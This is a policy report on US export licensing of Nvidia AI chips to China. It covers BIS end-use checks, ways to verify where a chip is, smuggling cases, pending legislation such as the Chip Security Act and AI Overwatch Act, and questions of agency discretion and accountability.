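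Opponents argue that selling the H200 to China helps a military rival. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the House committee in January 2026 that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation (The Star, *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*, 2026). Moolenaar (2025) objected that the H200 was generations beyond anything China could make. Chinese policy encourages the armed forces to draw on commercial technology, so civilian and military buyers are often hard to tell apart.

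In the most troubling application in the records, Nvidia asked on 6 April 2026 to sell 40,800 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service in Hong Kong. Lettall's parent group also owns 80% of a company whose parts go into Chinese missiles and the J-20 fighter, according to research that the conservative website RedState describes in *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026). Nvidia says it never shipped an H200 to Lettall and never will.

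The House committee found that every Nvidia and AMD application listed the risk of diversion as "low". Lettall received the same rating as a carmaker, so the ratings could not help officials judge which buyers posed more risk. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the Commerce Department had conducted any serious security review. The department replied that several agencies take part in its licensing decisions.

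The military argument is weaker as a reason to refuse every sale. Most of the named buyers run shopping sites, video apps and search engines, and want chips for those businesses. An army with a few important projects might need only thousands of chips, which it could get from Huawei or from smugglers even if BIS refused every licence. Large commercial sales matter more because they strengthen China's AI industry as a whole, and the armed forces can later use what it produces.

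Mast has taken both sides on selling chips to China. Fox News' *Trump's green light for Nvidia sales to China sparks alarm* reports that in December 2025, after a private explanation from Kessler, Mast described the decision to sell as part of a plan to "maintain our dominance" and increase market share. But in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks*, he says China buys chips only to take them from American companies, put its own companies ahead, or improve its military.

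Another objection to the controls is that refusing licences speeds up the development of Chinese substitutes. Chinese companies have worked harder on their own AI chips since the first controls in 2022. A customer that can't rely on Nvidia has a reason to buy a worse chip from Huawei and help improve it, and the customer's payments fund Huawei's next design.

However, China was already pursuing self-reliance. Its government set the goal of a world-leading chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls, and in 2026 it kept steering companies towards Chinese chips even after Washington approved the H200. Extra orders also can't help Huawei much while it lacks factory capacity and high-bandwidth memory, which some experts consider China's main bottleneck. Refusing licences probably strengthens Huawei more over five or ten years than over one or two.

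Moolenaar proposed a compromise in 2025. BIS would allow exports of chips up to slightly better than the best China can make in quantity, and raise the limit as Chinese chips improve. American companies could then compete with Huawei without giving Chinese developers chips much better than those they could get at home. BIS would need good intelligence about Chinese factories to set the limit. It would also need to cap the number of chips exported, since mediocre chips can provide a great deal of computing power in large numbers.

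### Evidence that could settle it

Chinese chipmakers' sales would be the most useful evidence of whether licensed H200s reduce dependence on Huawei. If they do, deliveries should leave Huawei with unsold Ascends, lower prices or cancelled orders. If Huawei keeps selling everything it makes at the same price, the H200s are only adding to China's total supply of AI chips. Quarterly figures for inventories and prices would show this better than announcements of new chips.

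To test whether refusal speeds up substitution, analysts would need to know how many working chips Chinese factories produce, their yields and their memory supplies. A rise in Chinese orders after November 2026 would not be enough evidence, because orders can grow while output stays the same. Analysts would also have to account for changes in the controls on chipmaking equipment, which could limit output even if demand rose sharply.

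Answering the military question requires records of who used the licensed chips and for what. Evidence that an army laboratory trained a system on Alibaba's H200s would directly support Pottinger. A lack of such evidence would mean little unless someone had inspected the data centres.

Comparing how many Ascends were bought by Chinese companies that received H200s and by similar companies that did not could be misleading. If Beijing lets a company import H200s only when it also buys Chinese chips, the companies with the most H200s may also have the most Ascends. H200 imports would then appear to increase Huawei's sales, when the real cause was a government order.

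## Who checks the chips after they have been shipped?

Suppose BIS licenses 1,000 H200s for a data centre in Johor on condition that they stay there. To find out later whether they are still there, BIS relies mainly on end-use checks, in which US officials visit the foreign buyer. Apart from a few pre-licence checks, these are post-shipment verifications, in which officials look for the goods and ask whether the buyer is using them as declared.

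If officials can't confirm that a buyer is genuine, BIS can put it on the Unverified List, which rules out most licence exceptions. If the goods have gone somewhere else, BIS can open an investigation or add the buyer to the Entity List.

### How many checks, and by whom

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The year before, it completed just over 1,440 in 60 countries.

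BIS's post-shipment checks cover everything it controls, and it doesn't publish how many involved AI chips. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, so it did roughly one check for every 17 applications. The share of exports checked is even smaller, because many exports don't need a licence. Until November 2026, most sales of AI chips to Malaysia and Singapore didn't need one.

Export control officers, whom BIS posts to US embassies and consulates, carried out about 88% of the checks. There were only 12 of them in mid-2025, according to BIS's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*. They worked from Beijing, Hong Kong, Taipei, Singapore, New Delhi, Dubai, Istanbul, Frankfurt, Helsinki and Ottawa, with none based in Malaysia, Indonesia or Thailand. If those 12 did 88% of the year's checks, each did about 135, or more than one every two working days, which leaves too little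 time after travel and paperwork to count the chips in a large data centre.

BIS has asked for a lot more money, and has received some of it.

| Fiscal year | Total for BIS | Enforcement unit | Enforcement posts | Officials abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, enacted | $191 million | $86 million | 247 | 12 (in mid-2025) |
| 2026, requested | $303 million | $192 million | 473 | 30 |
| 2026, enacted | $235 million | $122 million | 299 | 25 |
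| 2027, requested | $450 million | $301 million | 669 | 65 |

*BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) gives the 2026 total, and Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027* gives the 2027 request. Kessler gave Congress the latest enforcement figures. His 25 "enforcement officials stationed overseas" may include people whom BIS didn't count among the 12 officers a year earlier, so the number of inspectors may not have doubled.

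Congress provided $44 million of the $112 million increase that BIS wanted for 2026. BIS's field agents were already handling about 23 cases each, compared with six to ten for agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security. BIS's budget roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, but GAO found that it used the most recent increases mainly for controls on Russia and for a new office dealing with technology supply chains inside the United States.

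If 65 officials each did 135 checks a year, BIS could make about 8,800, nearly five times as many as in 2025, but these would have to cover aircraft parts and machine tools as well as chips. Avellar and Grunewald think that even $450 million would not give BIS all the resources its job requires. They therefore looked for methods that could be ready within about a year and would need few extra officials.

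### Ways to find out where a chip is

Several of the methods rely on private auditors accredited by BIS, but no such accreditation scheme exists yet. The ratings are estimates of how reliably each method would catch violations by opponents ranging from small brokers to state-backed companies.

| Method | Who would do it | Cost | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | Auditor, exporter or BIS | No figure; software could do much of the reading | Low |
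| Site inspection | BIS or auditor | High, mostly labour and travel | High |
| Video from fixed cameras | BIS or auditor | Lower than a visit, after installation | Medium |
| Video walkthrough | BIS or auditor, with the site's staff | Lower than a visit | Medium |
| Random return requests | BIS or auditor picks the chips; the owner ships them | Shipping, secure storage and trained staff | High |
| Location check by signal delay | Chip maker sets it up; exporter or owner runs it | Under $1 million for firmware, then $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers | High |

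In document tracing, a checker follows a random sample of chips from the factory to the final building through invoices, shipping records and warehouse receipts, and compares these with the licence. BIS already has the power to do this, though it's unclear how often it does. The method works best on direct sales by American companies and their subsidiaries. After a few resales the records are spread over several countries, and a dishonest trader can forge them.

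Site inspectors compare the hardware's serial numbers with the records and photograph what they find. But they need to know what should be there, and BIS often doesn't. Its licence files and export filings show what a company has received over the years, not what it has now, and the ordinary record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. The validated end user programme for data centres would have required them, but it ended without any members. Even without a log, inspectors might find, for example, that a company has bought 20,000 chips but its only building has room for 2,000, which would give BIS a good reason to investigate.

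Checking by video costs less than visiting, since nobody has to travel. Fixed cameras can watch a server room continuously, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras do with nuclear material. In a walkthrough, an employee carries a camera and goes wherever the auditor asks. Both methods have become less trustworthy because AI can now generate convincing video in real time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using cameras that sign their footage with a built-in cryptographic key and giving staff instructions they can't predict.

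Return requests would let BIS check chips without visiting the owner. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. An owner whose chips are in Shenzhen would struggle to get them to the one in Kuala Lumpur in time.

Sampling works well when many chips are missing and poorly when few are. The chance of picking at least one missing chip is

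1 − (1 − share missing)^(number of chips picked).

Suppose 500 of a site's 10,000 chips (5%) are missing. A random sample of 50 has a 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 100 are missing, the chance falls to about 39%. The same arithmetic applies to an inspector who checks 50 serial numbers on site.

Avellar and Grunewald expect return requests to add little to the repairs that data centres already do. They cite a group of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace 45 a year, so a sample of 50 would roughly double the number of chips its staff remove. The burden is small only if BIS takes small samples or spreads them over many sites. Nvidia's newer racks also mount several processors on one board, so returning one chip may put others out of use.

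BIS would also need a register of who owns which chip. It doesn't have one, and it would depend on foreign companies and governments to keep the entries for resold chips up to date.

### How a delay check works

A location check by signal delay works because nothing travels faster than light. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends a message to the chip. The chip signs its reply with a key that only it holds, which shows that the right chip answered. The server measures how long the exchange took.

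In ordinary optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. A faster connection wouldn't let a smuggler in Hainan reply within 10 milliseconds, because even at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, a signal could travel only 1,500 kilometres and back in that time.

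A fast reply can therefore prove that a chip is not in China, but not exactly where it is. Jakarta is also within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore, so one landmark and a 10-millisecond reply aren't enough to distinguish an Indonesian site from a Malaysian one. More landmarks, closer to the data centres, would narrow the area.

A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. Cables take detours and busy networks add delays, so a chip can look further away than it is. Its owner can also slow the reply on purpose. Someone who gained control of a landmark could falsify its measurements, so the companies or agencies running the landmarks would have to protect them well.

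The chip must also be running and connected. Chips in a warehouse or on a ship can't respond, and that is when diversion is easiest. If BIS had a register of when and where each chip should start work, a chip that never reported would be a warning. Without one, nobody would notice the chip was missing. The "High" rating seems fair for a chip already installed and registered, but generous for one that a middleman resells before anyone has plugged it in.

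Researchers have built a rough version for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia has been developing its own.

Knowing where a chip is also doesn't reveal who is using it. A GPU in Johor would pass every test in the table while a company in Shanghai trained a model on it. For that, Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of what cloud companies provide to each customer, which they rate "Medium". The cloud company would calculate

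computing used = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

and report the totals twice a year. BIS's later rule on remote access sets its threshold by speed, so an auditor checking compliance with it would mainly need the records of how many chips the data centre had assigned to each customer, and when.

### Inspections can fail

The three men charged in the Super Micro case in March 2026 allegedly conspired to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. One of them co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board. BIS, which helped lead the investigation, calls it the largest chip-smuggling case ever. The men face up to 20 years in prison if convicted.

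The indictment also alleges that the scheme included deceiving inspectors after servers had already left for China. No court has tested this allegation yet, but it is a reason for caution about a "High" rating for site visits. An inspector who relies on labels and staff statements can reach a false conclusion, and a clean report may then protect the smugglers from further questions. Avellar and Grunewald recommend having a powered-on chip prove its identity with its secret key, which is harder to fake than a serial number but takes longer.

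Inspectors don't always get in, either. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on the company's no-sale list after some inspections of shipments were blocked (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Megaspeed's claim that inspections found no illegal transfers could still be true, because the blocked inspections could not have found any.

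### How many chips are smuggled?

*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang also told the committee he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. He said the problem lay with "our customers' customers' customer" and gave no number.

In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to rely on indirect evidence, such as press reports about smuggling networks.

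The Super Micro case allows a different kind of estimate. Indosat's Blackwell racks cost roughly $43,500 per chip, including the rest of the equipment. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy

2,500,000,000 ÷ 43,500 ≈ 57,000 chips.

The money in the alleged scheme would buy about 93,000 H200s at $27,000 each, the reported price of the chip alone, but that leaves nothing for the rest of the server. The scheme may therefore have involved between 57,000 and 93,000 chips. Licensed sales delivered perhaps 90,000 to 130,000 H200s to China in 2026, so if the allegations are right, a single group of smugglers operated on nearly the same scale as the legal trade.

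This is not an estimate of all smuggling. The indictment covers one group, the servers may have held a mix of chips, and some may never have reached China. The cases investigators discover may also differ from those they miss. BIS counted 162 indictments in 2025, up from 112 in 2024, but these cover all kinds of goods, and the increase could reflect more smuggling or better policing.

Penalty totals are just as hard to interpret. BIS says they rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Cadence alone paid $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties, in a case that involved chip-design software and hardware, not AI chips.

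### What partner governments can do

BIS usually needs the local government's co-operation to inspect a data centre abroad. BIS describes Malaysia and Singapore as partners in preventing diversion, and says that recent US trade agreements require several countries to co-ordinate on enforcement.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips or move them through the country. Companies must also notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. This gives officials time to ask where a shipment is going, and makes it an offence under local law to send chips onwards in secret. However, the permit covers only chips that leave Malaysia, so a company can rent out a server in Johor to a customer in Shanghai without one. Smugglers who lie to BIS may well lie to Malaysian customs too.

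In early 2025 Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had deceived server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. The servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, and the case involved transactions worth about $390 million. Fraud is a useful charge because prosecutors only have to prove that the buyer lied to the seller, and don't have to enforce another country's export controls. But it depends on the seller having asked the buyer about the final customer.

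Malaysia attracts investment through its data centres and Singapore through its role as a trading hub, so neither government wants to frighten away honest business. The licence requirement that BIS imposed on both countries in November 2026 gives them a new reason to help, because BIS takes their co-operation into account in its decisions.

### Private inspectors

Private auditors could make more visits than BIS's few officers, and the companies that sell or own the chips could pay for them. They might also get into places where American officials can't, because a buyer can agree to audits in its purchase contract. BIS could run an auditing scheme much as it runs the private testing of H200s before export.

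A private auditor has no power to search a building or compel an answer, so an owner can refuse to cooperate. The refusal is useful only if BIS or the seller responds, for example by stopping deliveries. Avellar and Grunewald accept this limit, since all their methods are meant to detect violations and leave the punishment to BIS. Auditors would save inspectors' time, but BIS would have to investigate each discrepancy they reported, and its agents already have more cases than they can handle.

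Auditors may go easy on whoever pays them, and this risk could be greater in on-site inspections than in customer vetting, because a lenient auditor can choose which racks to open.

Nvidia has meanwhile begun to expand its own checks. On 30 November 2026, the day before congressional hearings into its exports began, Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

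TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on each server sends data about the chips to an Nvidia cloud service. Customers can use the results to show BIS where their hardware is. The software can also confirm a chip's identity cryptographically on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but not on Hopper chips, which include the H200.

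Nvidia has given no timetable for the requirement, no exact method for checking locations, and no penalty for refusing. The requirement also leaves out foreign buyers that aren't neoclouds, such as a reseller that never installs the chips. Still, Nvidia can make the software a standard condition of buying scarce chips, which BIS can't do quickly.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of checking. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced in May 2025, would have required exported AI chips to have location verification within 180 days. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to none in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Huizenga said the revised bill had benefited from advice from the administration and the industry, in the committee's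 *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

The changes are considerable. In the text that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed in June, the Commerce Department would first study the options and report to Congress within 210 days. It would issue a final rule within a year. Exported chips would then need a "chip security mechanism", and location checks by signal delay are only one way to provide it. The others include:

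- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- regular statements from an American company, or another that the department considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for;
- any other method that the department finds convincing enough.

A company like Microsoft could therefore vouch for its own data centres without any tracking. This is a sensible way to save effort, because Microsoft would risk a great deal by lying, but it also gives American cloud companies another advantage over foreign competitors.

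The bill would not instruct the department to require physical changes to chips, or mechanisms that might impair them, such as a remote off switch. It would allow, but not require, the department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and to make companies supply the information. Return requests and delay checks need such a record.

The requirement would apply when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so it seems not to cover chips already abroad that stay with the same owner for the same use. The department could also waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and ordinary export powers had failed to deal with foreign rivals' chips. It would have to send Congress a quantitative justification at least 30 days before any waiver.

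Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had argued that tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. That is harder to argue now that Nvidia is imposing its own tracking software on foreign customers. A better objection is that a system reporting chips' locations to an American company or agency could put off foreign buyers and might conflict with laws on where data may be sent. Under the June text, the department must take such laws into account.

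The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the Senate had included the bill and two others on chip exports in its version of the annual defence act. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bills needed to go into the final version, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. People familiar with the negotiations told her the bills had changed little, but the final text was not yet public.

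Congress still has to pass the defence act and the president has to sign it. If both happen before the end of December and the June deadlines remain unchanged, the Commerce Department will have until late 2027 to issue its final rule.

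## Who can question a licensing decision?

A provision of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), reproduced by FindLaw, exempts export controls from two parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how US federal agencies make decisions. The first part requires most agencies to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments, so companies can usually object before the rule takes effect. The second lets companies sue afterwards, and a court can overturn a decision that is arbitrary or that the agency has failed to explain.

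BIS must offer a hearing to a company it wants to fine, but not to one it stops from selling chips, however large the sale. The blocked company can appeal within BIS, or argue in court that BIS has violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers under the statute. A judge generally can't overturn a decision just because it seems unwise.

Congress put few firm limits on licensing decisions in ECRA (GovInfo, *Title 50—War and National Defense*). BIS must have a procedure for refusing exports that would seriously harm the American defence industry, and it must tell applicants why it turned them down. Congress only recommended that decisions generally take no more than 30 days and that BIS follow a 1995 executive order on licence applications. The other departments' rights to object and appeal therefore rest mostly on that order and on BIS's own regulations, and a president can change both.

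The president must also give two congressional committees advance notice and an explanation of changes to the export regulations, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §4821*. This provision gives the committees no power to stop the changes.

BIS can also act without changing the regulations. ECRA lets it impose a licence requirement on a single company "by specific notice", which usually means a letter. The government used this power in April 2025 to require a licence for Nvidia's H20, and BIS kept the same option in its remote-access rule.

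A letter from BIS works quickly and doesn't warn a customer under suspicion. But a competitor may not know the letter exists, and outsiders can't check whether BIS treats similar companies alike.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, an American AI developer, withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The department's export powers therefore cover AI models as well as the chips that run them.

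### Security rules in trade talks

The Affiliates Rule took effect on one day's notice. BIS said at the time that the rule closed a significant loophole. WireScreen, a company database, counted more than 20,000 affected Chinese entities. After six weeks, BIS suspended the rule in exchange for Chinese concessions on rare earths.

The suspension has since followed the truce between the two governments. They extended the truce by two months in September 2026, and BIS then extended the suspension to match, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) recounts. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) cites the agency's exemption from public comment but gives no policy reason for the extra two months. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) adds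 that BIS can bring the rule back without further notice.

Timura and Toussaint call this use of export rules as a "diplomatic bargaining chip" a departure from past practice. The loophole was as wide in November 2025 as in September. The new factor was China's offer on rare earths, which American manufacturers and arms makers need. The exchange may well have been worthwhile, but it means exporters can no longer predict the rules from the security risk alone.

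The US government lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 in July 2025, while it was negotiating with China over trade. It had imposed the restrictions, and then lifted them, by dealing directly with the companies, without publishing a new chip rule.

### Access and conflicts of interest

When officials have this much discretion, a company has good reason to get to know them. In January 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026), more than a dozen officials were writing the conditions for H200 sales. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, reportedly told them that he had met Trump and Jensen Huang, and that "He wants this to go fast." The officials presumably took "he" to mean the president.

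The story comes from a repost on a political website, and companies often urge officials to hurry. But if it is accurate, Teter was telling the civil servants writing rules for his company what their president wanted. They had no easy way to check whether he was right, and they had a strong reason not to get the president's wishes wrong.

Nvidia's lawyers also contacted the Commerce agents who were investigating Megaspeed. The department then handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to New York Times reporting described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The transfer could be innocent, since only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's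 family influenced his decisions, but so far this has not been established.

The decision to let approved companies in the United Arab Emirates receive chips without licences raises a similar problem. BIS's *News and Updates* lists the UAE's support for a recent US military operation among the official reasons.

Critics suspect that private business also played a part. The New York Times reported in September 2025 that MGX, the Abu Dhabi investor that BIS also plans to treat favourably, had used a digital currency from World Liberty Financial for a $2 billion investment. The families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff founded World Liberty, which announced the arrangement in May 2025, about two weeks before the White House announced the chip agreement with the UAE. The newspaper found no evidence that either side had offered one deal in return for the other. The White House denies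 any conflict of interest and says that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust.

BIS hasn't explained its choice of companies, and no court can make it do so under the Administrative Procedure Act. The timing alone proves nothing, but without an explanation the government can't easily dispel the suspicion, even if its reasons were sound.

It can also be unclear who made a decision. ECRA gives the main powers to the Commerce Secretary, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, and other agencies "as appropriate". The Treasury is not named, but BIS says the Treasury wrote the remote-access rule with the National Security Council. Congress can summon the head of BIS to defend the rule, but it has much more trouble getting testimony from the president's security advisers.

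### What Congress can find out

BIS has to keep licence applications confidential, so the public rarely learns which buyers it approved or on what terms. Congress has much better access, because the Commerce Department must give licensing information to the chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee on request, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025). The minority party can therefore get this information without winning a vote.

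Elizabeth Warren and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrats on the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees, used this right on 22 December 2025, two weeks after Trump announced the H200 sales. *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks, 2025) contains their request for information on the decision, due by 12 January. They argued that the sales contradicted ECRA's policy of restricting exports that add significantly to another country's military potential. *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales* (Virginia Business) reports that they also wanted to see every licence within 48 hours of its approval and to be briefed beforehand on how allies had reacted.

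BIS announced its conditions for the sales on 13 January, the day after the deadline. Members of Congress may have a right to see the files, but they can't make BIS wait while they read them.

They also can't publish the files unless the full committee first decides that withholding the information is "contrary to the national interest". Brian Mast's House Foreign Affairs Committee made that decision on 19 November 2026, when it released BIS's tables of chip licence applications for China. The committee described the release as the most detailed ever made under ECRA.

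Publication let outsiders look into the buyers. RedState, drawing on research by the New York Times and the intelligence company Strider, connected one proposed buyer to the family of Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed. Her sister has a significant stake in the parent of that buyer, New Century Lettall. A reviewer should have asked about these family ties, though they don't prove that anyone planned to divert chips.

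The release came six months after the last entry in the tables and two days after Nvidia said it had stopped H200 shipments, so it was too late to affect the sales. It also came at the height of the scandal over Jensen Huang, and a committee controlled by the president's party has less reason to publish awkward records in quieter times.

A law that Trump signed in August 2025 requires BIS to send the two committees an annual report on certain export applications. The report covers applications to export to companies that are in countries under a US arms embargo and on the Entity List or a similar list of military users. For each application, it gives the exporter, the item, the buyer and its location, the value, the date and the decision. It also includes the results of end-use checks. Akin Gump points out that Congress could already get all of this by asking, and that only the aggregate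 statistics are public.

The reporting law also does not cover the most controversial sales. Its reports are limited to listed parties, but BIS's conditions for the H200 exclude companies on the Entity List and military users, so the reports would leave out buyers such as Alibaba and Tencent. Congress would have to request the files on those sales separately.

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, which gives them the power to issue subpoenas. Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, has promised to investigate the administration's chip policy and Nvidia's leadership. Investigators will be able to ask for emails and testimony that licence files don't contain, such as records of Teter's conversations with officials.

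### The AI Overwatch Act

Mast's AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a chance to intervene before BIS issues a licence, using a procedure adapted from the one for large foreign arms sales. ECRA already has a weaker version, which requires officials to notify Congress 30 days before licensing certain exports to countries that support terrorism, but China is not one of them.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting "present". Mast offered the text as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June. Under Mast's amendment, a sale of controlled AI chips to a company based in China, Russia or another country of concern would go through these steps:

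1. BIS sends the two committees the application and the proposed licence, including the buyer, the quantity and the conditions.
2. It certifies that the sale will not harm US security, chip supplies for American customers, or the American lead in total computing power, and attaches its analysis.
3. It also certifies that the government has no information that the buyer supports the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern.
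4. BIS waits at least 30 days, or 60 if it sends the papers between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress is usually in recess.
5. If Congress enacts a joint resolution against the sale in that time, BIS cannot issue the licence.

The last step is weaker than it sounds because the president can veto a joint resolution, and he probably will if his own officials want to approve the sale. Congress then needs two-thirds of each chamber to override him, which is 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats will have at least 259 and 56, so they would still need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In 2019 Trump vetoed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and the Senate failed to override him.

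The certifications might restrain BIS more than the vote would. For example, officials could hardly certify that the government knows of no military links at Tencent while the Pentagon lists it as a Chinese military company.

Other parts of the June text would take decisions away from BIS altogether. The text would end existing licences for controlled chips going to companies based in countries of concern, including any unused H200 licences. BIS would have to reject new applications until two weeks after the Commerce Department gave Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The text sets no deadline, so officials could prolong the freeze by not finishing the strategy. Officials would also have to judge whether China would reduce its own chip production if it could buy American chips, which is the central question in the dispute over the H200.

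The bill would ban the sale of chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more. This would leave the H200 eligible for a licence but block Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The ban would also cover any data-centre chip that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 and has a TPP of at least 4,800, so Nvidia couldn't get around it with a new Blackwell variant just below 21,000.

In return, BIS could designate some American cloud companies as "trusted", which would let them use controlled chips outside the embargoed countries without a licence as long as they kept ownership and control of the chips. These companies would have to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and verify their compliance every year.

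David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, opposed the bill because it would limit the president's control over chip exports. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) also quotes the activist Laura Loomer, who warned that a Democratic House could use the bill to approve sales to China. That misreads the bill, which would let Congress block a licence but not grant one. Mast dismissed her objections as Nvidia's talking points.

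Darrell Issa, the Republican who voted "present", said that Congress was not a good regulator and worried that a review at the end of the process would hold up chip production, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. He suggested moving the review to the beginning. Congress would then know less about the final conditions, but both reviews could run at the same time. The committee also rejected a Democratic amendment declaring that H200 sales to China endangered national security.

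The White House later helped shape the bill without endorsing it. The Korea Times reports that it added provisions on Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. The bill is now in the same defence package as the Chip Security Act, awaiting a vote.

Accounts of the latest text differ. Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China, while Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on chips of Blackwell's class. Negotiators have not released the final wording, so it is unclear whether it still includes the 30-day review. Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century, but bills added to it can be dropped before it passes. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House persuaded negotiators to drop the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers first claim on AI chips.

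### Is wide discretion worth the cost?

Speed is probably the best argument for leaving these decisions to the executive. If BIS took comments for 60 days before imposing a restriction, Chinese buyers could use that time to stockpile chips. Officials also need some secrecy, because explaining why they distrust a buyer could expose an intelligence source, and licence files contain exporters' commercial secrets. A president who can lift a restriction quickly also has something to offer in negotiations.

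Laws are also hard to reverse. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman regrets voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US controls. Congress did not let the president relax the rules until 2013. BIS can correct a mistake much faster if it is willing to.

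The same article warns about Huawei's growth in China, where its AI chip shipments rose from more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 in the first half of 2026. Those figures suggest that Moolenaar's estimate of 200,000 Ascend chips for all of 2025 was much too low. But Huawei made these gains while officials had wide discretion over chip exports, so the figures don't show that fixed laws would help Huawei more than BIS's rules do.

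Discretion in licensing hurts companies that must plan years ahead. A data centre outlasts several trade truces, and its owner can't know which rules will still apply after the next one. Because decisions are confidential, companies without influence in Washington also can't find out whether better-connected rivals are treated more leniently.

The United States asks allied governments to give up sales to China for security reasons, including exports of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines. Complying is harder for those governments to justify at home when Washington suspends its own security rules for a trade deal. Timura and Toussaint report that BIS has also reduced its co-ordination with allies, although ECRA directs the president to seek their co-operation.

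BIS could explain itself better and still keep most of the benefits of discretion. The need for speed justifies issuing a rule before taking comments, but not ignoring the comments afterwards. BIS invited comments on the Affiliates Rule in September 2025 and, according to Crowell & Moring, did not consider them when it extended the rule's suspension more than a year later. BIS could also publish the number of AI chips it has approved for each country every few months, without naming buyers or revealing what it knows about them.

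## How does licensing compare with other ways to govern computing power?

A licensing officer makes one decision before a chip is exported, then relies on sellers and inspectors to report what happens to it. Other proposals would have governments track every chip, control chips while they run, or regulate the models trained on them.

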